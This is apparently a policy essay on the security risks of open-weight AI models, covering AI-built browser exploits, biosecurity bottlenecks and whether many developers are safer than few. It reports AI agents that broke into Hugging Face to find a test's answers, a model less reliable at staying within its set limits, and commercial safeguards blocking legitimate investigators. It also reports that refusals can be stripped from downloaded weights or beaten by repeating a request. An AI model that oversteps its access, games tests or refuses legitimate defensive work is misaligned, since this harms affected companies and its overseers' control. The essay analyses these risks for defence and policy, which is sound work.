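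That figure is the cost of an attack once everything is set up. The whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests, cost over $100,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it after the researchers reported it, so similar attacks should now be harder. Spending about as much on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. But Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to build an attack from two already known Chrome flaws, for about $20 and with 20 minutes of human attention. Epoch AI's result is therefore not very reassuring for Chrome users who are slow to update.

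A closed model had shown a similar ability a few months earlier. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June. The two studies measured success differently, so we can't calculate an exact lag from them. But they were less than five months apart, and the later one used a model that anyone can download.

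Both Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next update, fixes would be public for three and a half days on average before reaching users. GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours, and the researchers never gave the model more than 48. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship. Breaking into a computer through Firefox may require one flaw to take control of the process that handles a web page and another to escape from that process. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, reports that Mozilla also plans to stagger fixes for these layers so that attackers seldom have hints about both at once.

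Keeping a software flaw secret will help less if several people can find it. Researchers usually give a company up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. This practice assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. One security expert no longer believes that, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he had only a rough idea of what it was about.

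Most companies are in a much worse position than browser makers. According to Axios, most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet fixed, often because they have to test the fix or shut a system down to install it. Digital Today cites one flaw that attackers used 20 hours after it was disclosed and another that they used in less than 10, though the timing doesn't show whether they had help from AI. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organisations could eventually use AI agents to find and patch flaws in other companies' software without waiting for those companies to do it. That would shorten the delay, but a patch that the software's maker hasn't tested could break something important.

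Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall. The evidence so far suggests that defenders have the advantage if they can update quickly and have access to the best models. Everyone else is at greater risk, at least until their software's maintainers can fix it much faster.

### An open-weight model in defence

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was testing them, and they were essentially looking for the answers to the test.

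Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and none of the passwords and keys in those records left the company.

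Fortune (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack as well. Hugging Face's own account mentions the model only in the later analysis, after the intruders had spent a weekend moving through the company's systems. The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody can switch off or restrict. It is weaker evidence that such models make the world safer overall, because it's a single case and few victims have as much AI expertise as Hugging Face. Closed developers could also remove part of these models' advantage by approving security teams before an emergency. Hugging Face says the incident isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

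### Physical bottlenecks

Attacks with biological weapons require materials as well as knowledge, so governments can act on the materials. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, in which suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Better AI might teach a novice what to do with the DNA, but it wouldn't get the order past an honest supplier.

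Screening DNA orders leaves gaps. A customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, some laboratories can make DNA themselves, and a list of known sequences may miss a new design. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, and even these controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. DNA is a weaker bottleneck than uranium because thousands of ordinary laboratories need it. Hacking has no comparable bottleneck, so plans for cyber defence rely heavily on repair.

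Toner also suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in biosecurity and offers these as illustrations. They would also help against a natural pandemic, so the money wouldn't be wasted if the AI threat never materialised.

### Defensive technology and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants societies to speed up technologies that help defence more than attack, such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software. His reason is partly political, because easier defence would let people be safe without the powerful authority they need when attacking is easy.

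It can be hard to tell which technologies favour defence. A respirator has almost no offensive use, but a model that finds software flaws is equally useful for fixing and exploiting them. Whether it favours defence depends on whether defenders get it first and how quickly they can install fixes, so for such tools Buterin's approach also depends on the adaptation buffer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience should take priority over keeping AI in a few hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put defences where the harm occurs, for instance in email filters. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. Hugging Face's difficulty with commercial models fits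 both points.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with supporters of stricter controls largely about speed. They expect AI to transform society over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. That is plausible for most industries, which have to reorganise their work to use AI. But criminals don't need to reorganise to run a downloaded model, so some new threats could emerge very quickly even if the economy changes slowly.

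### Safety methods for many developers

When there are many developers, a safety method is of little use if only the richest can afford it. Methods that also improve the product will probably spread most easily. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used AI graders to score the model's work during training, and relied on a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. This makes it harder for a model to learn to cheat, so a company that wants a useful model has good reason to check its graders this way.

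Leading developers could also share what they learn. In a test that tempted models to attack forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber left them alone 99.93% of the time without a safety instruction, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, Clubic reports. That is a fall from 551 violations per 10,000 attempts to 7. If small developers could use the method behind this improvement cheaply, publishing it might do more good than a further improvement at OpenAI.

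Open-weight models are harder to safeguard. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users, but it can't do this once people run the weights on their own machines. It can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but UK AISI says users with the weights can often easily reverse this training. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

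A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers can leave it out of the training data or try to remove it later, which researchers call unlearning. Bernardi and colleagues list unlearning among the safeguards that are harder to undo. Teaching the model the missing knowledge takes data and skill, but a determined user may have both, or may simply give the model the relevant documents to read. The approach also suits biology better than hacking, because a model can program well without knowing much about dangerous biological viruses, but much of what a hacker knows is ordinary knowledge about software that any good programmer needs.

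Shared testing would spare small developers the cost of building their own tests. Almost any developer could afford to run its model on one of UK AISI's simulated networks, but few could build the network or interpret the results. It therefore makes sense for public institutes to do both for all developers.

Tests can affect publication only if they come before it. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had released it, so defenders could use the results as a warning, but it was too late to restrict access to the model. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, delaying the weights because of the cyber risk and giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay like this has little downside and adds directly to the buffer, and outside institutes could use it for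 testing.

### How competition raises the price of caution

Suppose a developer spends two months on extra safety tests before a release. If it leads its nearest rival by eight months, it gives up a quarter of the time in which it would have had the best product, but if it leads by only two months, it gives up all of that time. The tests cost the same in either case, but a developer with the shorter lead loses far more business by running them. As more developers crowd together near the frontier, more of them have leads this short.

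Governments can face the same pressure. If they think they are in an arms race, they may accept systems they would otherwise consider too risky. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this can backfire, because unreliable AI in critical infrastructure could lead to serious military mistakes and give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit.

AI developers' recent behaviour is mixed. Axios reported in August that Chinese developers were pressing ahead with models that were better at hacking, while some American developers slowed their releases over security risks. Yet Z.ai, one of those Chinese developers, delayed the release of its weights. Despite strong competition, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but less reliable at staying within the limits set for it. Companies can evidently still exercise some caution, but both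 decisions came soon after AI agents had broken into a real company, and that caution may fade as the memory of the break-in does.

An agreement among all developers to wait two months would remove most of this disadvantage, but each additional developer makes such an agreement harder to reach and more rewarding to ignore. Safety methods that add little expense or delay are more robust, because a developer can adopt them without trusting its rivals.

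### Whether many developers are safer than few

The simplest argument for having few developers is that one careless group may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

With *p* at 1%, the risk is about 5% for five developers, 39% for fifty and 99% for five hundred. To keep the risk from fifty developers to 5%, each would have to reduce its *p* to about 0.1%. A commenter on Bergal's post made a similar point about unsafe AGI.

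The formula exaggerates the difference in some ways. Small developers may have less capable models, and those who copy the same leader may share its mistakes, so their risks aren't independent. More importantly, the formula treats all disasters alike. A company or government that controls the only powerful AI could use it to dominate everyone else, and competent rivals make that much harder. Bernardi and colleagues list this wider distribution of power among the benefits of open development, along with outside scrutiny of models.

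Having many developers therefore reduces the dangers that require a dominant position but increases those that require only a capability. Which effect matters more depends on how good the defences are. If they can contain a careless group's mistakes, the extra mistakes may be worth accepting to prevent a monopoly, but if a single mistake can be catastrophic, having rivals offers little protection. The Hugging Face incident can support either side. The trouble came from one of the few leading companies, and the victim used a follower's model to investigate. But the intruders were trying to cheat on a test, and less restrained agents with wider aims might have done far more damage.

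Loss of control is the hardest case. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual version, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI. A society could plausibly notice and correct this. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that themselves act against humans. People have often adapted to criminals getting new weapons, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. If such a system could overcome any defence, whether any developer was careless would matter much more than how many were careful.

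### Attacks with no affordable defence

A weakness of adaptation is that some attacks may cost far more to defend against than to carry out. A software company can write one fix and send it to all its users for almost nothing. Protecting people from an engineered disease requires equipment or medicine for each of them, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Industrial sites are somewhere in between. Clubic reports that in a test by the security company Dragos on a simulated power plant, OpenAI's least restricted models found two unknown flaws in the plant's engineering software. Fixing such flaws can be expensive if the operator has to shut down the plant.

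One reply is that a defence can look unaffordable only because governments compare it with ordinary budgets. If a reusable respirator cost $20, a stockpile for 300 million people would cost $6 billion, which is a lot for a health ministry but very little next to the cost of a severe pandemic. However, poorer countries would need help to buy one, and a respirator protects only people who put it on in time.

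Defenders can also intervene where it is easier. They may not be able to protect everyone from a disease, but they may be able to stop most would-be attackers from getting the materials they need. A power company that can't fix every flaw can keep spare equipment and practise restoring the supply. These measures leave some risk, and even a small risk of the worst biological attacks may be unacceptable.

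For those few capabilities, the case for restricting access is much stronger. Toner accepts limited restrictions to gain time, and developers could still release open-weight models with the relevant knowledge left out. If no workable defence is in sight, the delay has to last until somebody invents one, and nobody knows how long that will take. Toner admits her strategy might fail in that case, or if several new threats arrived within a few years. She still prefers it to indefinite restriction because she expects restrictions to become more invasive and less effective as the capability gets cheaper.
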